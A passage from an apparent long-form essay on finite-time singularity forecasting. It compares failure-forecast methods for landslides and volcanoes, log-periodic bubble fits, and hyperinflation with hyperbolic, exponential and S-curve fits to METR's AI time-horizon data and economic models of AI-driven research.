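Before a slope collapses, it often creeps downhill, slowly at first and then faster. Patches of unbroken rock hold it back. Each time one breaks, the others carry more of the load and break sooner. In 1985 the Japanese researcher Fukuzono reported experiments in which artificial rain brought down test slopes. As a slope neared collapse, one divided by its speed fell towards zero in almost a straight line, so extending the line to zero gave a forecast of when the slope would collapse.

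Barry Voight extended the idea in 1988 to volcanoes and other failing materials. As Bell, Naylor and colleagues (2011), in *Forecasting volcanic eruptions and other material failure phenomena*, set it out, Voight's relation is

d²Ω/dt² = K(dΩ/dt)^α

Here Ω is the total movement so far, or the number of small earthquakes under a volcano, and K and α are constants. If A is the rate of change of Ω, the equation becomes dA/dt = KA^α, which is the growth equation from section 1 with α in place of r. Measured values of α lie between 1 and 2. When α is 2, the rate follows a hyperbola and its inverse falls in a straight line, as in this invented example.

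| Day | Speed (mm per day) | One over the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 13.3 | 0.075 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.050 |
| 15 | 40 | 0.025 |
| 20 | diverges | 0 |

By day 10, the inverse speed has fallen by half. If it keeps falling at the same rate, it will reach zero on day 20, which is the forecast. If a forecaster uses only the speeds measured on days 0 and 10, a second reading that is 10 percent too high moves the forecast to day 18.3, and one that is 10 percent too low moves it to day 22.5.

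The value of α matters more. If α is really 1.5, the inverse speed falls as the square of the time left, and a straight line fitted to the latest readings always predicts failure after half the true remaining time.

The slope's speed never becomes infinite. *Towards Landslide Predictions* explains that the divergence marks the change from creep to complete instability, when the slope's inertia starts to matter. In the example, the curve could in principle hold until extremely close to t*. Its speed is 200 millimetres divided by the time left, so it is only 20 centimetres per second one second before t*. The acceleration exceeds that of free fall only in the last seventh of a second. The 1960 hyperbola for world population, by contrast, had to fail decades before its singularity (section 4).

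### Three mines and a mountain

Open-pit mines suit the method because operators can watch their slopes closely. In *Forecasting Potential Slope Failure in Open Pit Mines*, Rose and Hungr report that the method predicted three large failures, of 1 to 18 million cubic metres, between two weeks and three months in advance. These were real forecasts, though three successes don't give a success rate. Many other examples are fits made after the event. A quarter of a century after the 1963 Vajont landslide in Italy, which sent a wave over a dam and killed about 2,000 people, Voight fitted a line to the data and wrote that a forecast would have been possible more than ten days ahead.

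The method did badly at first on Veslemannen, an unstable slope in Norway. Kristensen, Czekirda and colleagues (2021), in *Movements, failure and climatic control of the Veslemannen rockslide, Western Norway*, write that forecasters used it "relatively uncritically" during the first evacuation, in October 2014. The slope didn't collapse then. Rain had probably raised the water pressure inside it, making it speed up temporarily before it slowed again. Voight's relation assumes constant conditions, and a surge driven by rain can look like the acceleration before a collapse.

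The authorities then switched to speed thresholds and adjusted them at least once a year. By September 2019 they had raised the highest alarm 16 times, and the main part of the slope fell only after the last one. Petley (2019), in *Veslemannen in Norway*, reports that the 11 residents below had to leave their homes each time. The Norwegian authorities don't regard the first 15 as false alarms, because they warned of high danger rather than forecasting a collapse. Still, anyone who took each acceleration for an approaching singularity would have been wrong 15 times out of 16.

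The final acceleration began on 23 August 2019 without any rain. A straight line through the inverse speeds from that period puts the collapse 12 to 42 hours too late. Rain on 5 September made the slope accelerate more sharply, and a line through those readings puts the collapse at about four o'clock that afternoon, five hours too early. The errors are small, but Kristensen and colleagues chose the time intervals after the event, and they point out that fitting such a line is easier in retrospect.

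### Tests on many failures

*Performance of the 'material Failure Forecast Method' in real-time situations* (Boué, Lesage and colleagues, 2016) tested an automated version of the method on 64 build-ups to eruptions at Colima in Mexico, Piton de la Fournaise on Réunion and Merapi in Indonesia. The method successfully forecast half of the eruptions in hindsight, but only 36 percent in real time, using the data available at each moment. Real-time success rose to 83 percent among the cases that met the researchers' criteria for a reliable forecast. A forecaster who applies these criteria can therefore trust the method much more, but will get no usable date for many eruptions.

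All 64 build-ups ended in an eruption, so these percentages can't show how often the method would raise a false alarm, and a success rate means little without that figure. In *Predictability of volcano eruption*, Grasso and Zaliapin (2004) tested a much cruder rule on 15 eruptions of Piton de la Fournaise. They declared a five-day alarm whenever the number of earthquakes, averaged over five days, was high enough. In hindsight, this rule caught 65 percent of the eruptions with alarms in force less than 20 percent of the time, though many alarms were false. Alarms placed at random for 20 percent of the time would catch about 20 percent of the eruptions. A singular fit should have to beat simple rules like this one, which involves no singularity.

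Some of the error comes from the standard method, which fits a straight line to the inverse of the rate. Bell and colleagues generated 200 artificial sequences that all failed on day 1,000. In the last third of that period, the standard method gave too early a date for every sequence. One reason is that taking the inverse exaggerates low readings. If an instrument records a true rate of 10 as 5 one day and 15 the next, the inverses average 0.133 instead of 0.1. Noise affects the slow early rates most, so the line starts too high and falls too steeply. For the September 1989 eruption of Etna, the standard method routinely gave dates that had already passed when the forecast was made. Fitting the rates directly, with a realistic model of the noise, removed nearly all the bias in the simulations but still dated the Etna eruption too early.

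The largest collection of singular fits covers 109 past events: 49 landslides, 32 eruptions, 17 glacier break-offs and 11 rockbursts, which are violent rock failures in mines. These fits add the log-periodic waves described in section 4 to the power law. *LPPLS* (short for "log-periodic power law singularity"), a summary of the work, reports that the waves significantly improve the fits. It leaves forecasts made in advance to future work.

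If finite-size rounding is at work, larger systems should follow the divergence for longer. This couldn't be tested for world population (section 4), but it can be tested with this collection because its slopes and glaciers come in many sizes. Lei and Sornette (2026), in *Universal scaling between precursory duration and event size across mechanically driven geohazards*, find that the acceleration does last longer before larger failures, roughly in proportion to the width of the mass that breaks off. The relationship is loose, however, and eruptions don't follow it. By their figures, a mass as large as the one that fell at Veslemannen could accelerate for anywhere from two days to more than three years, and that one accelerated for 109 days.

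Reviewers of *Universal scaling between precursory duration and event size across mechanically driven geohazards* doubted that the result was as general as the title. An anonymous referee objected that events may have been included because they accelerated clearly, and that the fitted model itself produces the durations. Another referee, Stefan Hergarten, said readers would be more interested in how well the model predicts the date of an event from an incomplete record.

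Lei and Sornette (2026), in *A robust multi-indicator framework for landslide early warning*, ran a smaller test of that kind, replaying three landslides using only the data available at each date. The predicted dates scattered widely until the last days or weeks. At Preonzo in Switzerland, where about 210,000 cubic metres of rock fell in May 2012, they kept fluctuating almost to the end. One possible reason, from *Endo-exo framework for a unifying classification of episodic landslide movements* (2024), is that the slope's speed followed two different power laws in succession, so a fit to the first would have used the wrong exponent for the second.

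Lei and Sornette therefore don't use the singular fit alone to trigger an alarm. Their proposed warning system relies mainly on changes in the statistics of slope speeds, such as a growing share of unusually fast days. It would have turned red six days before the collapse at Preonzo and about three weeks before the one at Veslemannen. A referee of *A robust multi-indicator framework for landslide early warning* (2026) noticed that some of the fits gave failure dates that had already passed, and asked whether the system gave the fits so little weight because they predicted badly.

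Forecasters may be able to predict failure without fitting a singularity. *Primary creep encodes time to failure across laboratory and natural systems* (2026) proposes estimating the time to rupture from the duration of the first stage of creep, when the movement is still slowing down.

### A formula for bubbles

Log-periodic fits came to finance from rocket engineering. *Predictability of catastrophic events* recounts how Sornette's group found log-periodic waves in the cracking noises of pressure tanks for the European Ariane rocket, then started looking for them in other systems. The proposed feedback in markets is imitation, in which rising prices attract buyers whose purchases make prices rise faster. *Financial bubbles* (2014) defines a bubble as a period of unsustainable growth in which the price rises ever more quickly, through a series of corrections and rebounds. The formula is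 the same as in section 4, with the logarithm of the price in place of population.

When the model's exponent z is between 0 and 1, as it usually is in these fits, the price stays finite at t* and only its growth rate diverges. In the model, t* is the most likely time for the bubble to end, which may happen through a crash or just a levelling off.

The waves help to date the end of the bubble because the intervals between their peaks shrink by a constant factor. Suppose three peaks come eight months and then four months apart. The next intervals should be two months, one month, half a month and so on, so the bubble should end four months after the third peak. If the third peak arrives one month later, the intervals are eight and five months, and the remaining ones add up to more than eight months. A one-month error in locating one peak can therefore double the predicted wait, and real prices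 have many small peaks to choose from.

In *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions* (2013), David Brée, Damien Challet and Pier Paolo Peirano found that the quality of the fit depends strongly on some combinations of the seven parameters and hardly at all on others. The predicted end date, t*, belongs to the second group, so quite different dates can fit almost equally well. Brée and his colleagues argued that the published windows for the end of a bubble were probably too narrow.

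Vladimir Filimonov and Didier Sornette addressed the fitting problem in the same year. They rewrote the formula so that a computer searches for only three of the parameters and calculates the other four directly, which usually leaves one best fit instead of many competing ones. The group also publishes a range of dates from many fits rather than a single day. These changes improve the method, but a better search can't extract information about t* that the prices don't contain. Lei and Sornette used the improved procedure in their landslide replays, and the predicted dates were still scattered.

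### Sealed forecasts

Sornette's group also tested its market forecasts in public, which few forecasters do. In its Financial Bubble Experiment, which began in November 2009, the group first published only a digital fingerprint of each forecast, then revealed the full text about six months later. Anyone could use the fingerprint to check that nobody had altered the text. The group promised to reveal every forecast, including the failures.

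In *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2009) named four assets in the first round. They later judged that Brazil's main stock index and gold had changed course within the predicted windows, that a European bond index had done so just before the forecast, and that cotton was still in a bubble. But a change of course can be mild. Gold set a new record within two weeks of that judgment, and in September 2011 it passed $1,900 an ounce, far above its price during the experiment.

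The third round was much larger. In *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (November 2010), Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky identified 27 bubbles and gave likely end dates for 25, mostly as windows of a few weeks. By their own "somewhat subjective" scoring, at least 15 of the 25 forecasts earned the best mark for timing and at least three earned the worst.

About 20 of the 27 assets had a major correction within three days of the last data in the analysis. One worldwide dip could account for many of the successes, so they can't count as independent. Prices also dip often, so to show skill the group would need to compare its windows with windows placed at random on other fast-rising assets.

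The scoring was also lenient. The group forecast that the silver bubble would most likely end between 13 and 18 November 2010. Silver had a correction that month, but its price in Swiss francs then rose by more than half before crashing in early May 2011. Woodard and colleagues gave this forecast the middle mark. The experiment is good evidence that the group could find assets rising unusually fast, but much weaker evidence that it could predict when the rise would end.

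### When money is replaced

During hyperinflation, people who expect prices to soar spend their money at once and demand higher wages, which makes prices rise even faster. *Finite-Time Singularity Signature of Hyperinflation* describes this feedback with a power law that diverges at a finite time t*, and argues that an earlier double-exponential model was only a discrete-time approximation to it. By Ord's theorem (section 2), prices that adjust in steps of a fixed length can't diverge in finite time, so this argument requires the steps to get shorter. The steps do get shorter in severe hyperinflations. By the autumn of 1923, for example, many German employers were paying wages every day.

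The same work predicts that hyperinflation will end somewhat before t*, because governments and central banks have to act before prices become infinite. In November 1923, Germany introduced the Rentenmark, worth a trillion of the old marks. In August 1946, Hungary replaced the pengő with the forint at a rate of 4 × 10^29 to one.

The infinity here comes largely from the choice of measure, as with the time horizon in section 5. An infinite price level means that the old money is worth nothing, but the price of bread in gold or foreign currency stays finite. A singular fit can indicate that a currency won't last much longer, but politicians decide when to replace it. These fits also describe past inflations, so they don't show how well anyone could have predicted the date of reform.

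### Why repetition matters

In each of these fields, the divergence represents a rupture or a reset. For slopes and some eruptions, t* also gives a rough date for that event, so the ambitious reading from section 1, which did badly for world population, has support there.

Part of the difference is that engineers know how a landslide will end without relying on the fitted curve. A heavy mass of rock on a steep slope has to fall once nothing holds it up. Engineers can also measure the load, the rain and the spread of cracks, and they have observed Voight's relation in laboratory samples under constant load. The mechanism in markets is less certain. Imitation may well drive a bubble, but a change in interest rates can end it on any day, and traders who act on a forecast can change the outcome.

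Repeated events also let forecasters learn from their mistakes. Boué and colleagues had dozens of eruptions to compare, so they could find out when to trust a fit. At Veslemannen, the authorities learned from five years of surges how rain affected the slope, and learned to watch its foot more closely than its faster-moving upper part.

World history and the development of AI have each happened only once. If a predicted date passes uneventfully, forecasters can refit the curve, but they can't test the new fit on a second world or count how many similar accelerations faded. An economist looking at the curve of world output in 1973, just before growth slowed (section 7), had no record of comparable worlds to help judge whether the recent acceleration was the final one or would fade, as accelerations at Veslemannen did in rainy autumns.

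AI researchers can repeat experiments on parts of the process, such as how much an AI system speeds up a programming task. These experiments can help establish the mechanism, but they don't provide a set of completed AI transitions against which to check a predicted date. It also isn't clear what event the date should predict, because AI progress could depart from its fitted curve in several very different ways (section 4). A geologist who forecasts a collapse can check whether the rock has fallen.

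## Can data tell a hyperbola from an exponential or an S-curve?

Forecasters have to judge a singular curve for AI progress by how well it fits one short record, most often METR's series of time horizons for successive AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. People have fitted hyperbolas, exponentials and S-curves to nearly the same horizons and reached opposite conclusions. The data rule out several specific forecasts but aren't yet enough to distinguish the shapes.

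### Three futures for the same two years

Suppose an AI's horizon starts at one hour and follows a hyperbola that diverges in month 48:

H = (48/(48 − t))^4

The table compares it with an exponential that doubles every six months and an S-curve with a ceiling of 100 hours. All values are in hours.

| Month | Hyperbola | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
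| 12 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| 18 | 6.6 | 7.1 | 7.7 |
| 24 | 16 | 14 | 15 |
| 30 | 51 | 28 | 27 |
| 36 | 256 | 57 | 44 |
| 42 | 4,096 | 114 | 63 |
| 48 | diverges | 228 | 78 |

For two years, while the horizon grows sixteenfold, the exponential stays within 13 percent of the hyperbola and the S-curve within about 20 percent. Real measurements are much less precise than that. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Data that noisy couldn't separate the three curves in month 24. By month 36, the hyperbola is 4.5 times as high as the exponential, but the S-curve is still only about a fifth below the hyperbola because it doesn't reach its midpoint until month 38.

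On a graph with a logarithmic vertical scale, an exponential is a straight line, a hyperbola bends upwards and an S-curve bends downwards. The shapes therefore differ in their bend, which is much harder to measure than their slope. A hyperbola of the form C/(t* − t)^q diverges after a time of q/g, where g is its current growth rate (this is the formula from section 1, with q = 1/(r − 1)). A forecaster can measure g, the slope, fairly well, but the predicted wait is also proportional to q, which depends on the bend.

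### A hyperbola that fitted too well

In 2025, soon after METR measured OpenAI's GPT-5, a forecaster reported that a hyperbola fitted the horizons much better than an exponential. The total squared error was 0.209 for the hyperbola with q = 2 and 1.29 for the exponential.

Another forecaster checked the code and found that it had fitted the hyperbola to the raw horizons but the exponential to their logarithms. A fit to raw values minimizes squared errors in hours, so long horizons dominate it. A curve that is 10 percent off misses a two-hour horizon by 12 minutes and a two-minute horizon by 12 seconds, so the first miss counts 3,600 times as much. In a fit to logarithms, the two misses count equally. The exponential was therefore judged by a standard it wasn't fitted to meet.

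Fitting both curves to raw values cut the exponential's error to 0.107, about half the hyperbola's. Fitting both to logarithms favoured the exponential by an even wider margin. The first forecaster accepted the correction. METR had already reported, using older data, that an exponential fits the models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than a hyperbola or a straight line.

The mistaken fits are still useful, because they show where the predicted date came from.

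| q | Fitted t* |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 |

The third date happens to fall two days after the population singularity predicted in 1960. Each step in q, which the forecaster chose, moves the date by 181 to 196 days. This is close to what the formula q/g gives with g taken from the data, since the corrected exponential grows at 184 percent a year and one divided by that rate is 198 days.

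The error kept falling until q reached 40, which would put the singularity in the 2040s and r at 1.025, very close to an exponential. The forecaster considered only values of q up to 3, for two reasons that did not come from the data. Similar exponents in physics are usually around 1, and the forecaster assumed that AI able to do month-long tasks would be at most a few months from doing tasks of any length.

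The first three dates have now passed. On the curve with q = 3, AI would have been completing month-long tasks by late July 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours in November.

### An S-curve already past its midpoint

The same mismatch of scales can make growth seem to be ending. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. It put the curve's midpoint at 6 June 2025 and concluded that AI capabilities might soon level off. The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

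Ge and colleagues fitted the S-curve to raw horizons, while METR had fitted the exponential to their logarithms. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. They say they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to replace them with their own.

Newer models soon exceeded the S-curve's ceiling. A standard S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, which here was June 2025. METR's estimates on either side of that date were about 110 minutes for o3 and 137 minutes for GPT-5, so the fitted ceiling must have been roughly four hours. METR had already added Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about five hours, in December 2025. Opus 4.6 followed two and a half months later, and even the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling.

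Ge and colleagues also propose a model in which a system's capability is the product of two S-curves. One represents the base language model and the other its training to reason step by step before answering. In their fit, the base curve passed its midpoint in November 2024, and the reasoning curve was projected to pass its midpoint in June 2026. They prove that a product of several such curves, spaced evenly in time, keeps rising steeply until the last one levels off. On this account, the trend lasts as long as new technologies keep arriving, and past horizons don't show whether another one is coming. This is a good reason not to trust any extrapolation very far, including an exponential one.

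METR avoids S-curves for a related reason. An S-curve looks like an exponential before its midpoint, and METR warns that small differences in the data can therefore produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

### Four shapes on equal terms

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, used the same statistical method to fit four curve shapes to METR's results, which avoids mismatched scales. The method estimates each AI's ability and each task's difficulty together, much as examiners do for students and questions. Ability here behaves like the logarithm of the horizon, so a straight line in ability means exponential growth in the horizon.

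All four shapes fitted about equally well. Their forecasts for when the horizon will reach a month, and then 125 years, were very different.

| Shape of ability over time | One month (average) | 125 years (average) | 125 years (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
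| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never | |

None of these four reaches infinity at a finite date, so Moss also tried a model with a singularity. This Bayesian analysis starts with a range of plausible dates, called the prior, which the data then narrow or shift. Here the data hardly changed the range, so anyone who fits this model will get back roughly the date they started with. The horizons therefore provide almost no information about when a singularity would happen, though this isn't evidence against one.

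A METR researcher replied that most of the shapes would fit badly if Moss included models going back to 2019, and guessed that an exponential or something slightly faster would fit best. Moss added the older models and still found little difference between the shapes. But the longer record had a visible kink around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, which a single smooth curve fit poorly.

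### Predicting data the curves haven't seen

A flexible curve can fit old data closely and still predict badly, so it is better to test it on data it wasn't fitted to. The research group Epoch AI did this in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), which compares eight curves on four measures of AI capability: METR's horizon, Epoch's own index of many benchmarks, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

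For METR's horizon, Epoch fitted each curve to models released by January 2024 and recorded the curve's errors on later models. It then added the next model, refitted the curves, and repeated this until the data ran out. Epoch had decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each fit. It also checked whether dropping any single observation would change which curve ranked first.

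On three of the four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, the fourth measure, a single straight line did best. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on those conditions. However, Epoch AI also had only about a year of earlier results, which made a change harder to detect.

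The result favours a break in the trend over a smooth acceleration, but not decisively. Several upward-bending curves predicted almost as well on individual measures. Epoch also chose to separate reasoning models from other models when it already knew that reasoning models had done well. That hindsight favoured the split, and a forecaster in early 2024 wouldn't have had it.

Nor did Epoch test the ordinary hyperbola on METR's data. It took the logarithm of the horizon first and then fitted

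log H = a + b/(t* − t)

In an ordinary hyperbola, the horizon itself is C/(t* − t)^q. If the logarithm of the horizon follows a hyperbola instead, the horizon rises far more steeply, as in some of the stock-market fits in section 4. The steeper curve's poor performance is therefore weak evidence against a gentler singularity.

### How one jump can look like acceleration

Suppose a horizon quadruples every year, and a new training method in the fourth year gives it a one-time extra fourfold boost. Its yearly growth factors are then 4, 4, 4, 16 and 4. At the end of year 4, the doubling time seems to have fallen from six months to three, and on a log scale a curve that bends upwards will fit better than a straight line. A forecaster who assumes the latest pace will continue will predict a horizon for year 5 that is four times too high, and a singular curve, on which the pace keeps rising, will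 overshoot by more.

The apparent trend depends on when the jump occurs. If it comes in the first year, the factors are 16, 4, 4 and 4, and growth in the same horizon seems to be slowing down.

Irregular releases can also mislead. In Li and colleagues' random-step model, capability first doubles after an average of 4.17 months if each improvement adds 5 percent, but 14.95 months if each one multiplies capability by ten, even with the same initial underlying growth rate. A company that switches from rare large releases to frequent small ones could therefore seem to speed up even if its underlying progress did not. Epoch repeated its test with daily values, partly to guard against this.

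The question came up again in November 2026 with private data from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether AI is speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the assessment's main finding is that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 18 months, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times.

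dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways in *dprkay's Shortform* and suggested that the points fit quite well with a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep. METR had argued against a jump alone, but dprkay's version also includes a faster trend, and 1.63 is inside METR's interval. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the matter. In any case, different rates before and after October 2025 show only one change of pace. A singularity requires the pace to keep rising, and we would need data from a third period to see that.

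### Doubling every 3.6 months

In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues estimate that METR's time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. METR's January estimate of the doubling time was 131 days (4.3 months) for the period since 2023. METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days (6.4 months) for the period since 2019.

Doubling times that fall from 196 days to 131 and then to about 110 could result from a single break in the growth rate as well as from an approach to a singularity. *METR Time Horizons* calculates from the January data that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year since. Those rates correspond to doubling times of 7.6 and 3.6 months. An average that starts in 2019 includes years at the slower pace, one that starts in 2023 includes only one such year, and a more recent one includes none. The November figure equals the pace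 that *METR Time Horizons* had already found for the period since 2024, so it shows no further acceleration and no sign yet of the slowdown that the same post expected in 2026 or 2027.

Extrapolating the recent fall in doubling time gives a very uncertain date for a singularity. On a hyperbola, the doubling time falls linearly to zero. If it fell from 4.3 to 3.6 months between January and November 2026, it would reach zero in early 2031. But the 95 percent interval around the January estimate ran from 107 to 161 days, or about 3.5 to 5.3 months. Starting from the upper end, the same calculation gives the summer of 2028, while at the lower end the doubling time hasn't fallen, so the calculation gives no singularity.

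Comparing individual models is even less reliable. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, so reaching 27 hours by November 2026 implies an average doubling time of 4.2 months. But Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, and counting from there gives a doubling time of nearly eight months, which would suggest a sharp slowdown. Neither comparison is sound, because METR measured the 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. Cotra's median forecast in January 2026 was 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Cotra thought that was much too low, but the November figure is close to it.

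The new horizon also covers only tasks whose answers a program can check. METR also tested models on more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A curve fitted to checkable tasks may not describe progress on open-ended work.

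### When the measure bends the curve

Some errors in the horizons don't affect the shape of the curve. If every human completion time is overestimated by a factor of two, so is every horizon, and the doubling time stays the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and that a plausible systematic error could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

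ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one possible bias that would be more serious for a forecast. If METR's stronger professionals tended to attempt the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks are too short. The error would then grow with task difficulty and could change the doubling time.

The tasks used to measure AI ability can also change the shape of the curve. In an October 2026 statistical study, Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Their own estimates of AI ability, which don't assume a steady link between human time and difficulty, still followed a trend almost identical to METR's exponential one. But they see no reason to expect the roughly steady link found for most tasks of up to a day to continue for longer ones.

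Suppose ability rises steadily, by enough to double the horizon every four months. If going from one-day to ten-day tasks adds only as much difficulty as going from one-hour to two-hour tasks, the horizon will jump from one day to ten in four months. That would look like a singularity, even though ability was still rising at the same rate. If difficulty instead rises unusually steeply beyond a day, the horizon will seem to level off in an S-curve.

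A related claim is that horizons grow hyperbolically when forecasters measure AI against human reliability instead of a fixed success rate. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so this kind of horizon is the task length at which an AI's success rate falls to the human rate. It can go to infinity very suddenly. Suppose people have a 50 percent horizon of 8 hours and a slope β (the exponent in METR's success curve) of 0.5, while an AI has a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours. If the AI's slope is 1, its success rate falls to the human rate at 32 hours. That length rises to 64 hours with a slope of 0.75, 512 hours with 0.6, and 16,384 hours with 0.55, and it is infinite with 0.5. The AI's 50 percent horizon stays at 16 hours throughout. A hyperbola may well be the right shape for this measure, but its divergence means only that the AI has become as reliable as people at every task length.

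What a series measures also matters. Pedersen fitted hyperbolas to several AI-related series, and only a count of research papers favoured a finite date. That count reflects researchers' attention to a subject, which can grow explosively while the technology improves at a steady pace.

### Tests for a singular fit

Anyone who proposes a singular curve should also fit competing curves to the same data on the same error scale. For horizons, that scale should be logarithmic, because the uncertainty is multiplicative rather than a fixed number of minutes. The 2025 hyperbola failed this test, and the S-curve of Ge and colleagues has not yet passed it.

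The singular curve should also predict models released after the fit better than an exponential does. Success over six months would be stronger evidence for faster-than-exponential growth than for the predicted date of the singularity, because a singular curve and a double exponential can make almost the same short-term predictions. Publishing the forecast before the new models arrive, as Sornette's group did with financial bubbles, would stop anyone from choosing the curve in hindsight.

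If growth is hyperbolic, t* should stay roughly where it is as new data come in. The fitted date for world population moved 28 years later when the data were extended by 30 years (section 4). A forecaster who refits an AI curve after each release should publish all the fitted dates, along with the results for different values of q. If the date depends mostly on q, as it did in 2025, the data haven't determined it.

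The hardest alternative to rule out is a break followed by steady exponential growth. If the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, horizons will grow tenfold in the year after November 2026. A hyperbola with the same current growth rate and q = 4 would grow about 31-fold in that year and diverge in about 21 months. With reliable measurements of long tasks, METR could probably tell these two apart by the end of 2027. With q = 20, the hyperbola would diverge in almost nine years and grow 11.6-fold in the first, which is too close to tenfold for any current measurement to distinguish.

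## Does AI that improves AI lead to a finite-time singularity?

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected human intelligence to be "left far behind".

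Good's argument explains why improvement could repeat, but it doesn't establish how much better each machine is than the last or how long each one takes to build. If every gain were half the size of the one before, an endless series of machines would add only twice the first gain. Whether repeated improvement produces explosive growth depends on these quantities, and economists have a model that makes them explicit.

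### When AI supplies the researchers

The model starts from the research equation of Charles Jones (section 7), which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* writes as

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, or how much AI work a given amount of computing power can do. L is research labour, and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate each other's efforts. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

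If L stays fixed and β is positive, the percentage growth rate of A falls as A rises. But suppose AI can do research as well as people can. Research labour is then the computing power C devoted to research, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so L = CA. Substituting this gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

When C is constant, this is the growth equation from section 1 with r = 1 + λ − β. It has a singularity exactly when λ is greater than β.

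The table shows one case on each side of that line. Both have λ = 0.75 and start at A = 1 with a growth rate of 100 percent a year, compounded continuously.

| Year | β = 0.5 (r = 1.25) | β = 1.25 (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 256 | 6.3 |
| 4 | diverges | 9 |
| 10 | no value | 36 |

In both columns, AI does all the research, and doubling A doubles the AI workforce, which raises research output by 68 percent. With β = 0.5, the next 1 percent gain in A takes 41 percent more research, so the growth rate rises by 19 percent with each doubling and A explodes in finite time. With β = 1.25, the next 1 percent gain takes 138 percent more research, so the growth rate falls by 29 percent with each doubling and A does not explode.

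Ord points out that this models an efficiency explosion, since A measures how efficiently AI does its work, not how intelligent it is. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### Estimates on both sides of the line

Researchers usually estimate the ratio λ/β, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. The model diverges exactly when this ratio is above 1. If research effort doubled five times over some period and efficiency doubled six times, the ratio would be 1.2.

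Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this approach in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and judged that the ratio could well exceed 1. In a follow-up the same year, Davidson and Tom Houlden gave a median estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. An earlier study by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho got about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, though progress in a chess program may not resemble progress in language models. These estimates fall on both sides of 1, so a singularity is possible but far from established.

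Even if we knew the ratio exactly, we couldn't calculate the date of a singularity from it alone. A ratio of 1.2 could mean λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, which makes r 1.1, or λ = 0.96 and β = 0.8, which makes r 1.16. If growth starts at 100 percent a year, the first combination leads to a singularity in 10 years and the second in a little over six.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones derived a broader condition in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In their model, A is technology in the whole economy, and a richer economy builds more machines. If output is proportional to A times the cube root of capital, then capital grows in proportion to A^1.5 in the long run. If machines also do all the research and λ is 1, there is a singularity when β is below 1.5. With fixed computing power, β has to be below 1, so capital growth allows a singularity at higher values of β.

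The model can diverge even if people still do some of the research. For example, if research output rises only as the square root of the number of machines, the model diverges only if β is below 0.75. But this assumes that more machines can always make up for a shortage of people. If some human tasks are essential, they eventually limit how fast research can go, and there is no singularity until machines can do them too.

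### What could slow the loop

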